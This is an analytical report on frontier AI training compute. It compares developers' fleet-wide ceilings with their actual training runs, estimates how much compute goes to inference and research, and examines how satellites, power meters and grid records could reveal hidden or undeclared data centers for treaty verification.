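In 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI explained to Transformer why OpenAI had not yet attempted a run of 10^27 FLOP. He estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of the year, and that such a run would need at least 200,000 and probably more. OpenAI would have had to commit about half its GPUs to it for three months, which he said "would be pretty irresponsible". It needed those chips to serve users, which by one estimate took 44% of its compute, and to run experiments to find out which methods are worth using in a large run.

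You's figure is easy to reproduce. Performing 10^27 FLOP with 8-bit numbers in 90 days at 35% utilization takes about 186,000 H100s. That is nearly half of the 384,000 H100e that Epoch AI now thinks OpenAI had. (OpenAI's 500,000 GPUs presumably included slower A100s.) With 16-bit numbers, the run would have needed 371,000 H100s, or almost the whole fleet.

The article also gives a much higher requirement of 800,000 chips. This figure comes from multiplying GPT-4's 25,000 A100s by 100 and dividing by three, because an H100 is about three times as fast. It is four times the 200,000 figure because 100 times GPT-4's compute is closer to 2×10^27 FLOP than to 10^27, and because the threefold speedup applies to 16-bit numbers. Each of these differences doubles the number of chips.

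Location was a second obstacle. In early 2025, Colossus 1 was the only known site with enough chips for the run, so OpenAI would have had to train across several data centers.

The ceiling of 2.3×10^27 FLOP was therefore correct, because OpenAI's chips could have done the work, but it was a bad forecast. You's argument depends on what OpenAI had to lose, so it is weaker for a company with few customers. xAI seems to have used about 40% of its 100-day ceiling to train Grok 4. Grok 4 was not markedly better than models trained with less compute, and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result".

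You's analysis also covers how often OpenAI could increase its training compute a hundredfold. Doing so every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You considered unrealistic. Every three years might be feasible, with capacity growing about fivefold each year. OpenAI's fleet grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, close to that pace. You expected the next pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP in 2027.

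### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, fell short of 10^27. Epoch AI concluded that it had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it came out six months later and OpenAI's fleet was growing quickly.

The main reason was a change in training methods. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. From around September 2024, new methods for training models to reason made post-training much more productive. Epoch AI estimated that these methods let a developer cut pretraining roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could now be trained with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

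That explains why OpenAI could build a better model with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributed this to a lack of time. Reinforcement learning experiments are slower and more expensive on a larger model, and they also need tasks and data that take months to prepare. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been outperforming OpenAI's at coding. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve to users, though Epoch AI wasn't sure how much this influenced the decision.

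Despite the smaller run, OpenAI's total spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. By mid-2025 its fleet had a ceiling of about 4.9×10^27 FLOP. Even if GPT-5 used almost as much compute as the highest estimate for GPT-4.5, the headroom had grown to a factor of about ten.

Part of the drop may also depend on what counts as training. Developers can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that trained the larger one. If OpenAI did this for GPT-5, including that compute would raise GPT-5's total and bring it closer to the ceiling.

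Epoch AI expected runs to grow again. Developers were increasing post-training compute so quickly, perhaps tenfold every four months by one estimate, that it would soon make up much of the total. Further increases would then require larger runs. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, and warned that with so much new capacity available, growth in training compute "could come back with a vengeance".

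### Did OpenAI use its headroom in 2026?

OpenAI released GPT-5.5, known internally as Spud, in April 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model "a new base" and "a new pre-train", according to *GPT 6*, a web page that collects statements about OpenAI's models. He also said it brought together about two years of research.

Better evidence came in November, when OpenAI published some of its pretraining results. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), describes how well the company's base models predict unseen text. It measures this by log-perplexity, also called loss, which is lower when predictions are better. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

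*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results for models released since 2022. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that, about seven times as fast. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, so the improvement may be larger or smaller on other kinds of writing.

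One explanation is that OpenAI finally used chips it had been accumulating. gw (2026), a commentator on the forum LessWrong, offers this as the default hypothesis in *gw's Shortform*. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and used its saved-up research and a "compute overhang" in a series of larger runs. Five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, which is long enough for another major run if such runs take the usual three to four months.

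The loss data are consistent with that explanation but can't confirm it, because better methods also lower the loss, and Brockman's remark suggests that OpenAI introduced many at once. Without knowing how much each contributed, nobody can convert the improvement into FLOP.

By the end of 2025, hardware was certainly no longer an obstacle. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied about 170,000 of them for 100 days. You's objection had been that the run would take about half of the fleet, but a year later it would have taken about a tenth. The table's rule of thumb, which divides OpenAI's year-end ceiling of 1.0×10^28 by ten, gives 10^27 FLOP for its next large run, with a plausible range of about 3×10^26 to 4×10^27. OpenAI may well have reached 10^27 in 2026, earlier than You expected, but it has published no figure that would show whether it did.

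Outsiders may also miss the largest runs. OpenAI's loss data include an internal model. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI says the public probably knows about the largest models of any period, but its dataset omits models that developers have never revealed, and new models appear in it only after a delay.

This makes recent headroom figures harder to trust than older ones. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run when the model was more than a year old. OpenAI's fleet may have reached 5 million H100e by late 2026, and the ceiling for a fleet that size is about 3×10^28 FLOP, 60 times the compute of Grok 4. Larger, undisclosed runs probably account for some of that gap.

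## Where does the rest of the capacity go, and could it be redirected to one run?

The best data, which come from OpenAI, suggest that serving users explains only part of the gap between ceilings and real runs. OpenAI spent about a quarter of its compute budget on inference in 2024 and about half in 2025. The rest went to research and development (R&D), and only a small share of that paid for the final runs of released models.

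### OpenAI's budget in 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI estimated the 2024 split from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown investors. OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on inference. It also listed $1 billion for research compute, one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which brings the full research compute cost to $2 billion and the R&D total to $5 billion, or 74% of $6.8 billion. The assumption matters little, because R&D would still be 69% of the total if only $1 billion were counted. The documents date from September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection.

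Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $8 billion on R&D compute in 2025, half of its compute budget, which would correspond to about 900,000 H100e. The investor research firm Sacra puts OpenAI's inference costs that year at $8.4 billion. Together, the two figures nearly equal the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing, though they may come from the same leaks.

TechSpot reports that OpenAI's R&D spending in 2025 included $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft. If all of that bought compute, R&D accounted for 65% of OpenAI's cloud budget. But that would leave only $5.7 billion for inference, well below the $7.5 billion cost of revenue in the company's accounts, so some of the $10.59 billion probably paid for other things.

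Companies can also book inference costs under unexpected headings, such as sales and marketing. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) lowered their estimate of sales and marketing spending because it included the cost of running models for free users.

These figures all exclude the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. At Epoch AI's high estimate, those chips equal 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. Adding them would raise the 2025 inference share from 50% to 60%. So inference may well use most of the capacity that runs OpenAI's models, but it doesn't use most of the 1.74 million H100e used to calculate OpenAI's ceiling.

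### What the 2026 filings reveal

OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to testimony by Greg Brockman that Epoch AI cites. Sacra gives a projection of $14.1 billion for inference, which would be 28% of that budget.

The projection looks low. OpenAI's revenue was $12.4 billion in the first half of the year and had reached an annual rate of $40 billion in July. If it stayed at that rate, revenue for the year would be about $32 billion. Sacra puts OpenAI's gross margin at 33%, so serving customers would cost about $22 billion, or 43% of the $50 billion compute budget. More than half would still be left for R&D if OpenAI spends the full budget.

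In March 2026, Denain and Wu hoped that stock-market filings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would soon provide better data. Anthropic's filing, published in October, reports compute and infrastructure as a single expense, without separating training from inference. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts that expense at $5.6 billion for the second quarter, and Sacra puts it at $9.9 billion for the third.

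Revenue can still help bound inference's share of compute. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.3 billion on compute and earned $1.2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Unless Anthropic was serving customers at a loss, inference took no more than about half of its compute. This is consistent with Epoch AI's view that most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training.

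A year later, revenue had grown 14-fold and compute spending only 3.8-fold, so inference's share has almost certainly risen, but it is unclear by how much. Epoch AI considers gross margins of 40% to 80% plausible for Anthropic. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue was 1.72 times compute spending, so those margins would mean that inference took between 34% and slightly more than 100% of compute spending.

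SpaceX's filing is no clearer, because it combines xAI with the social network X.

| Developer and period | Compute spending | Share for R&D |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | 50–65% |
| OpenAI, 2026 (planned) | $50 billion | 57–72% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.3 billion | At least half |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | 0–66% |

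### How much R&D compute goes into final runs?

Epoch AI found that OpenAI's final runs took 9.6% of its R&D compute spending in 2024, or about $480 million. Denain and Wu later made similar estimates for two Chinese developers that had published their R&D compute spending before listing in Hong Kong.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
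| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Applying these shares to a ceiling could therefore leave out a developer's largest run of the year, because the run for a very large model kept for internal use would count as other R&D.

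The method compares a year of spending with the models released about a quarter later, because companies pay for a run months before the model comes out. For most models, the analysts estimated FLOP and converted it to dollars.

GPT-4.5 was an exception, because Epoch AI knew more about its cluster than its FLOP and so estimated its cost from the cluster. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The logarithmic midpoints of those ranges give a cost of about $390 million, so GPT-4.5 probably accounts for around four-fifths of OpenAI's total. The low ends give $130 million and the high ends about $1.2 billion.

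MiniMax's share also depends heavily on its Hailuo 02 video model, which cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Leaving out all Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the R&D total still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high because its disclosed spending covers rented compute but not the hardware it owns.

Denain and Wu suggest that followers can spend a larger share on final runs because they learn from the leaders which methods work. MiniMax fits this idea, since Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai doesn't fit, and three companies are too few to confirm or reject the idea. Cunningham's estimate for Chinese developers in general is similar: the final run may use a fifth or less of a program's compute.

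### Why a share of spending is not a share of FLOP

Two activities that cost the same can perform very different amounts of arithmetic. Experiments crash, wait for researchers to look at the results, and leave chips idle between jobs, while engineers tune a final run to keep its chips busy. Let s be the share of spending that goes to final runs and r the ratio of their utilization to that of other R&D. If every chip-hour costs the same, the share of R&D FLOP that goes to final runs is:

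s × r / (s × r + 1 − s)

If s is 10% and final runs are twice as efficient as other work, final runs perform 18% of the operations. If they are three times as efficient, they perform 25%. Prices complicate this further, because a dollar buys more rated speed in Trainium chips than in Nvidia chips.

The share of spending is more useful than the share of FLOP for adjusting a ceiling. If every chip-hour costs the same, the share of spending equals the share of chip-time. The ceiling already includes an assumption about utilization during training, so using the FLOP share would count the efficiency of final runs twice.

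### Turning a ceiling into an expected run

In the simplest case, the fleet stays the same size all year. If half of the year's compute goes to R&D and a tenth of that goes to final runs, final runs get 5% of the year's compute. One run using the whole fleet for 100 days would take 100/365, or 27%. This ceiling is about 5.5 times the expected compute of all the year's final runs combined.

Real fleets grow, and the ceilings in the earlier comparisons mostly use the number of chips at the end of the year. If a fleet grows steadily by a factor of G over the year, its average size is this fraction of its final size:

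(1 − 1/G) / ln G

OpenAI's fleet has roughly quadrupled each year, and for G = 4 the fraction is 54%. The next table gives every amount in days of work by the year-end fleet.

| | Constant fleet | Fleet that quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| Whole year's compute | 365 days | 197 days |
| Final runs, at 5% of the year's compute | 18 days | 10 days |
| Whole fleet for the last 100 days | 100 days | 83 days |
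| Ceiling from the year-end chip count | 100 days | 100 days |
| Ceiling divided by final runs | 5.5 | 10 |

If a fleet quadruples over a year, the first 100 days provide 15% of the year's compute and the last 100 days provide 42%. A developer that wants one very large run therefore has good reason to do it late in the year.

The factor of ten matches the typical headroom for known runs. This agreement is encouraging, but the two calculations are not independent because both use GPT-4.5. The factor also treats all final runs as a single run. If the largest run takes four-fifths of their combined compute, as GPT-4.5 apparently did, the factor rises to about 12.

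Other plausible shares change the answer more. OpenAI's shares for 2024 imply that final runs got 7% of the year's compute, which gives a factor of seven. A developer that used 74% of its compute for R&D, like OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6% of that for final runs, like MiniMax, would have a factor of three. If inference grew to two-thirds of a developer's compute and final runs still got a tenth of the R&D share, the factor would be about 15.

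### How demand sets a floor under inference

A company with customers can't devote all its chips to training without turning some customers away. An analyst can estimate the minimum number of chips needed for inference by dividing the amount of text the company processes for customers each day by the amount one chip can process in a day.

Cunningham provides the numbers to do this for DeepSeek, which has reportedly been allocated about 16,000 Huawei Ascend chips. If all of them ran V4 Flash, the smaller of DeepSeek's two main models, they could in theory process about 24 trillion tokens a day. If they all ran the larger V4 Pro, they could process 6.9 trillion. Networking delays, failures and uneven demand reduce these totals to 11–17 trillion for Flash and 3.1–4.8 trillion for Pro. All of these figures include both input and output tokens.

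V4 Flash handles an estimated 70% of the traffic from AI agents. If the same mix applies to all traffic, the fleet's practical capacity is about 6 to 10 trillion tokens a day, or roughly 500 million per chip.

Cunningham estimates demand at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, based on DeepSeek's revenue and prices. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, accounts for about 1.1 trillion alone. Serving 3 trillion tokens a day would take about 6,000 chips, and serving 10 trillion would take about 20,000, more than the whole Ascend fleet. The free chat service would need additional chips.

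So serving paying customers probably uses at least a third of the Ascends, and possibly all of them. An estimate of what DeepSeek could train without cutting service should therefore exclude at least 6,000 chips. But this minimum is only commercial, and DeepSeek could lower it by raising prices, limiting free use or moving customers to the smaller model. Moving customers would free a lot of capacity, because V4 Pro takes about 3.5 times as much chip time per token as the smaller model.

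### What holds capacity in place

Lost revenue is the most obvious cost of moving chips away from customers. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would give up about $18 billion in sales if it stopped serving customers for 100 days. It would still have to pay its suppliers, while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Many of them would presumably move to a competitor, and some would never return.

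Supplier contracts can raise or lower the ceiling. Anthropic has committed to spend $542 billion to $567 billion on future compute and infrastructure, with some contracts lasting up to 20 years. These commitments give it a large fleet, but not an entirely secure one. Amazon, Google and Microsoft both supply Anthropic and compete with it, and Anthropic warns in its filing that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". Either SpaceX or Anthropic can cancel their $1.25 billion-a-month agreement before it expires in May 2029, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in the newsletter capefearadvisors.

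Some chips would also be much less useful if a developer moved them from inference to training. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of three to five Ascends in inference but eight to ten in training. DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascends are therefore equivalent to about 4,000 GB300s for serving users but only 1,600 to 2,000 for a large training run. Inference depends mostly on memory bandwidth, where Huawei is only about a factor of two behind. The gap is wider in arithmetic speed and in the constant communication between chips that training requires.

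Developers also can't freely reassign the chips that cloud companies use to run their models. OpenAI's claim on Microsoft's chips weakened further in April 2026, when a new agreement ended OpenAI's 20% share of the revenue from models hosted by Microsoft.

Anthropic will probably gain more control over its chips. It has begun leasing its own data centers under a program called Anthropic Direct, with $125 billion of rent due over five years. Outside partners will manage the buildings, but Anthropic will no longer depend on a competitor for that part of its fleet.

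### What could free it

A developer can most easily redirect the chips it already uses for research, because moving them doesn't reduce revenue or require anyone's permission. The next table applies this to OpenAI at the end of 2025, with the usual assumptions of 100 days, 35% utilization and 8-bit numbers. The first row uses the factor of ten from the growing fleet.

| What OpenAI would have to give up | H100e | Training compute (FLOP) |
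|---|---|---|
| Nothing (usual share for final runs) | — | 1.0×10^27 |
| All other research for 100 days | 900,000 | 5.4×10^27 |
| Its own customers as well | 1.74 million | 1.0×10^28 |
| Microsoft's customers for OpenAI models as well | 2.2 million | 1.3×10^28 |

Pausing research would increase the compute available for one run fivefold, and turning away every customer as well would double that. Serving users therefore explains a fairly small part of the gap between OpenAI's actual training runs in 2025 and the largest run it could have done. Most of the gap comes from experiments, unreleased models and how short the final runs are.

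A company that skipped its research experiments would risk wasting the large run. The risk is lower for an actor that already has a proven recipe, either copied from a competitor or stolen. Denain and Wu observe that such an actor could reproduce a leading model for a fraction of what it originally cost to develop. A follower with 900,000 H100e might therefore come much closer to its ceiling than a leader with the same number.

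A government could remove most of the commercial obstacles. In a war or another emergency, it might order companies to suspend service, override their contracts and pool chips from several of them. It could also compensate them for lost sales. But the chips would still be in different buildings and often come from different makers, so the government would face the same networking problems as a company.

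Idle hours are a more ordinary source of spare capacity. Demand varies over the day, so a company that can handle the busiest hours has unused chips at other times. Cunningham expects DeepSeek's fleet to run evaluations and generate synthetic data alongside customers' requests. Anthropic has software that assigns work to different kinds of chips at different cloud companies, and Forlini reports that it took years to build. But idle hours are poorly suited to a pretraining run, which needs the same large group of chips around the clock.

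A developer can also take capacity from other companies by outbidding them. The five leading developers used less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI suggests that much of the rest went to smaller developers of language models, companies running open-weight models, and systems for video, biology, robotics and recommendations.

OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world total at that point. In an illustration by Epoch AI, if they started at 20% and quadrupled their fleets each year while the world's stock tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI also considers their demand the most likely cause of a roughly 30% rise in GPU rental prices in early 2026. A ceiling on next year's training compute should therefore allow for chips that others own today.

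### Reinforcement learning uses the same chips as serving users

In reinforcement learning, training and inference are mostly the same kind of work, because generating and scoring answers is inference. Companies count it as R&D because no customer sees the output.

At Reflection, about 80% of the chips used for reinforcement learning were doing inference. Chips doing inference can be spread across many sites and can be types that handle pretraining badly. Cunningham concludes that DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascends could plausibly handle much of its post-training while also serving its current customers. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from prepared examples, is harder to move to such chips because every step updates the parameters across the whole cluster.

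This makes chips for serving users more useful for training than one would expect from their location and design. Suppose OpenAI had moved the half of its fleet that served users at the end of 2025, about 870,000 H100e, to reinforcement learning for 100 days. At 10% utilization (Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% for this work), the chips would have performed 1.5×10^27 FLOP. That is less than a third of what they could do at 35% utilization, but three times the highest estimate for Grok 4.

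A developer could redirect some capacity to a training run without stopping service, by using the same chips to generate answers for the run at night and serve customers during the day. The share of the fleet serving users would then vary by the hour, and annual spending figures can't show how the chips were used.

It also makes the 10% share for final runs a less reliable guide to the future. That figure comes from 2024, before reinforcement learning used a large part of training compute. If more compute now goes into released models, the final-run share should rise, unless compute for experiments has grown just as quickly. No published data show which has happened.

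### What an actor could do and what it probably will do

With its fleet at the end of 2025, OpenAI could have performed about 10^28 FLOP in a single 100-day training run, provided the network allowed it. If it allocated compute as it has in the past, its final training runs would use about 10^27 FLOP. The larger figure holds regardless of what OpenAI intends, while the smaller one is a forecast that assumes OpenAI will keep using compute to serve customers and run experiments.

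Treating the ceiling as a forecast would usually overstate the next run's compute about tenfold. It is more dangerous to multiply the ceiling by 5% and call the result a limit, because that assumes the developer won't change its priorities, and a limit should hold even if they change.

How close an actor comes to its ceiling depends on what it would lose by redirecting its other compute to one run. xAI, which had few customers in early 2025, came much closer than OpenAI did. A state that had copied a working method and didn't care about sales would have even less reason to keep compute for other uses.

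A developer can also change its priorities faster than it can expand its fleet of chips. A new data center needs permits, power and months of visible construction, but a developer could move research chips to a single run by internal decision, which would leave no trace in sales figures, customs records or the outline of a building.

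## Can outsiders see what a facility is doing, and which facilities they have missed?

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) uses two terms from arms control. Correctness means that the known chips are doing what their owner has declared, and completeness means that the count includes every chip that could train a model. A ceiling depends only on completeness, because it holds regardless of what the chips are doing but fails if outsiders have missed some of them. Checking correctness as well would give outsiders a better idea of how close a developer was to its ceiling.

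### What can satellites show about a running data center?

Satellite images show a data center's construction much better than its later use. Analysts may be able to use images of the foundations to estimate how many rows of server racks the building will hold, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Once the roof is on, the only regular sign of activity may be cars in the parking lot.

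Heat is a better sign that the computers are running. A thermal camera in orbit could probably detect warm roofs, chillers and substations. In March 2026, the company SatVu launched a satellite that takes thermal images at a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. But chips give off heat whether they are training a model or running one for customers, so a thermal image wouldn't show which they are doing.

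Images don't reveal who is using the chips either, and developers often rent chips under secret agreements. Epoch AI has estimated the capacity of Google's Omaha site building by building but lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)".

### Why training makes power draw rise and fall

In each step of a large training run, all the chips calculate at the same time, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange gradients, which takes less. The cluster typically repeats this cycle about once a second.

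*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a model based on published power measurements. In this model, calculation fills 55% to 80% of each cycle, and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. The power draw of a cluster that uses 100 MW while calculating would therefore swing by about 30 MW roughly every second. Grid and data center operators already treat such swings as an engineering problem.

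Inference has no shared rhythm of this kind. Each server handles its own stream of requests, which start and finish at different times, and the mix of requests changes at every step. Each server's power still fluctuates, but the fluctuations partly cancel out across servers. Independent fluctuations add up as the square root of their number, so 10,000 servers together fluctuate only about 100 times as much as one, compared with 10,000 times as much if they were synchronized.

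### Detecting the cycle with a power meter

Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a meter on a building's power supply could pick out the training cycle. They had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated one. In each simulation, one large job had 90% of the peak computing power, and eight small training and fine-tuning runs shared the rest. The large job was either training or inference, and the detector had to classify it from five minutes of meter readings.

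The main difficulty is that the cycle's length varies. No step can finish until the slowest chip does, so an overheated GPU or a congested link can slow the whole run for seconds or hours. The detector therefore cuts the recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency in each piece. It then looks for a peak whose frequency changes only gradually from one piece to the next. Engineers developed this technique for sonar, and astronomers use it to search for gravitational waves.

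Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that 1% of the simulations without a large training run would trigger it. The detector then found every training run whose frequency drifted moderately and 96% of those with the most drift. A simpler test that looks for one fixed frequency found 98% of the steadiest runs but only 23% of those with moderate drift. These results are for operators that don't try to hide their training runs. Hiding them is possible but costly.

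The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each one over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A meter that filters out fast changes before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second.

Ordinary utility meters are too slow to distinguish training from inference. Parshall reports that about 85% of US commercial meters are smart meters that record every 15 minutes or every hour, so each reading averages over hundreds or thousands of training steps. Somebody would have to install a faster meter, so this method suits an inspector with legal access better than a researcher with a satellite image. Parshall finds that fast meters could also distinguish training from inference further up the grid, away from the building.

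A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window would produce about three false alarms a day at a facility that never carried out a large training run, because a day contains 288 windows. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the windows into a single test, which raised three false alarms over 2,000 simulated days without a large run.

### What a regular cycle doesn't prove

These results come entirely from simulations, which is their biggest weakness. Published measurements give some support to the simulated training, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the simulated inference themselves and haven't checked it against real recordings. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, false alarms will be more common.

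A test on one chip wouldn't answer the question, because a single chip doesn't have to synchronize with others. On one A100, the training cycle changed the power draw by only about 0.4%. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure a real cluster but don't yet have the equipment.

The detector also finds any regular cycle, including those that don't come from training. Some inference produces such a cycle, for example when many chips process a large batch of evaluations in step. The A100's power management produced one every two to three seconds. An inspector could list the cycles that a facility's equipment produces without training and ignore them later, much as gravitational-wave astronomers do with known interference. Even a genuine training signal wouldn't show how large the run was, or whether it was a small run the operator was allowed to do.

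The largest training runs may have slower cycles than the detector covers. Kimpson and colleagues searched for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, but each step of Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt run would take 4.8 seconds. A verifier could extend the search by analyzing longer pieces of the recording. Reinforcement learning is harder to detect because most of its chips may be running inference to generate answers.

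Researchers have tested sensors inside the server on real hardware. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites a study that measured a GPU's electric current to tell training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for model families new to the classifier. The sensor in that study worked about a million times as fast as a practical building meter.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tests a different kind of check on a single H200. The check learns from recordings of the declared work and flags anything else, so it needs no examples of training runs. Its accuracy depends on the quality of those recordings. Both approaches require access to the servers, which outsiders rarely have.

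### How many sites are missing from public databases?

Metering can't cover facilities that nobody has found. In early December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its data center database covered 46% of the world's operating AI capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. That was up from about 15% in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

The gap is still large in absolute terms. Epoch AI lists 96 sites with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power. At a typical 1,000 H100e per megawatt, these sites would hold about 15 million H100e. If that is 46% of the total, about 18 million H100e are running elsewhere. Across the interval for that share, the number elsewhere ranges from 4 million to 35 million.

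Most of the sites missing from Epoch AI's database are probably not secret. The database concentrates on the United States and on sites that opened in 2024 or later, and it misses many sites below 100 MW. Epoch AI also usually starts from news reports, company announcements, social media and other databases, so it tends to find places that somebody has already written about. Sometimes it finds one site while examining another, as when its researchers were looking at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio and noticed new Amazon and Microsoft data centers nearby.

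An earlier dataset was less complete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that its list covered 10% to 20% of world capacity in March 2025. The list had a matching machine for only about half of the largest known training runs. Coverage varied by company and type of chip, from 43% of Meta's chips to 3% of ByteDance's and less than 4% of Google's TPUs. Nvidia and AMD sell to many customers and benefit from publicity about successful projects, while Google had less reason to publicize machines it built for its own use.

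Because coverage is uneven, an analyst can't correct one company's total by dividing it by the average coverage. At 15% coverage, the 149,000 H100s on the list for Meta would imply that it had nearly a million, but Meta had announced 350,000. The same correction would turn 95,000 Google TPUs into about 630,000, but public estimates put the number above 4 million. A ceiling based on these corrected totals would be too high for Meta and too low for Google by a factor of more than six.

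### What sales totals reveal

Sales figures can be used to detect these gaps because they include chips in buildings that nobody has found. Epoch AI calculates its coverage by comparing the capacity of the sites it tracks with a world total based on chip sales, so an error in that total causes an error in the estimated coverage.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses the same kind of subtraction to bound how much capacity could be hidden. It starts from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million chips, which appear to be H100-equivalents. Epoch AI had linked 15.7 million to a named company and another 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect researchers could trace much of this remainder, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

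They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. With the usual assumptions, a million H100e could perform 6×10^27 FLOP, or 12 times the estimate for Grok 4. The bound also assumes that companies with known chips aren't hiding any of them, but knowing that Google bought a chip isn't enough to determine which building it is in.

Buildings missing from the database have less effect on a compute ceiling based on a company's chip purchases, because that count includes chips wherever they are. They matter more for a ceiling based on the company's largest site, which would be too low if that site were missing. This is unlikely for a gigawatt site, which is very hard to overlook, but quite possible for a smaller developer's largest site.

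### How small a site can outsiders find?

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably reveal data centers above about 10 MW, mainly from their cooling equipment. Their evidence is a single study of an image classifier, which recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed four smaller ones, the largest of which was 3.2 MW. Below 10 MW, data centers increasingly resemble ordinary commercial buildings.

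The Federation of American Scientists is less optimistic, and warns that even very large data centers may look too generic to find without a known location. Both views could be right, since recognizing a data center in a given picture is easier than searching a whole country for one. A search would also turn up many data centers that have nothing to do with AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW.

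How much a missed site matters depends on the purpose of the count. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100e, which could perform 6×10^25 FLOP in 100 days. This amount of compute is less than 1% of OpenAI's fleet ceiling at the end of 2025, so missing one such site would hardly change an estimate for a leading company. But it is six times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so one missed site would be enough to violate a treaty with a limit that low.

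### Looking for data centers in electricity records

Electricity records could extend the search to smaller sites. Apart from small losses, all the power that enters part of the grid must show up on customers' meters, so a shortfall reveals a load that the meters haven't recorded. AI servers also run day and night, unlike most businesses. Parshall measures this with the load factor, average demand divided by peak demand, which is about 0.5 for a typical business and close to 1 for a site that trains around the clock. In a sample of 796 buildings that drew more than 50 kilowatts on average, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9.

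Parshall calculates that a run of 10^27 FLOP within two years would need about 20,000 H100s, assuming 8-bit numbers, 40% utilization and no interruptions. The two-year limit comes from the formula for the longest run worth starting, using the slower progress that Parshall expects under a treaty. The chips and their cooling would draw about 32 MW, three times the size at which satellites can reliably detect a facility.

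Much smaller loads are visible in grid data. One draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered. Parshall estimates that such a cluster draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes, and finds that one with its own meter is usually easy to identify.

Utilities already search for hidden loads of this size. The Canadian utility BC Hydro compared readings from about 9,000 devices to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. Parshall estimates that a typical site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts. The growers had been taking about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, and BC Hydro cut that by more than 80%.

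Where electricity records are inconclusive, inspectors could visit buildings at random. The table gives Parshall's estimates for the inspectors' worst case, with a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years:

| Size of the undeclared run | Inspections per year |
|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 800 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 6,700 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 40,000 |

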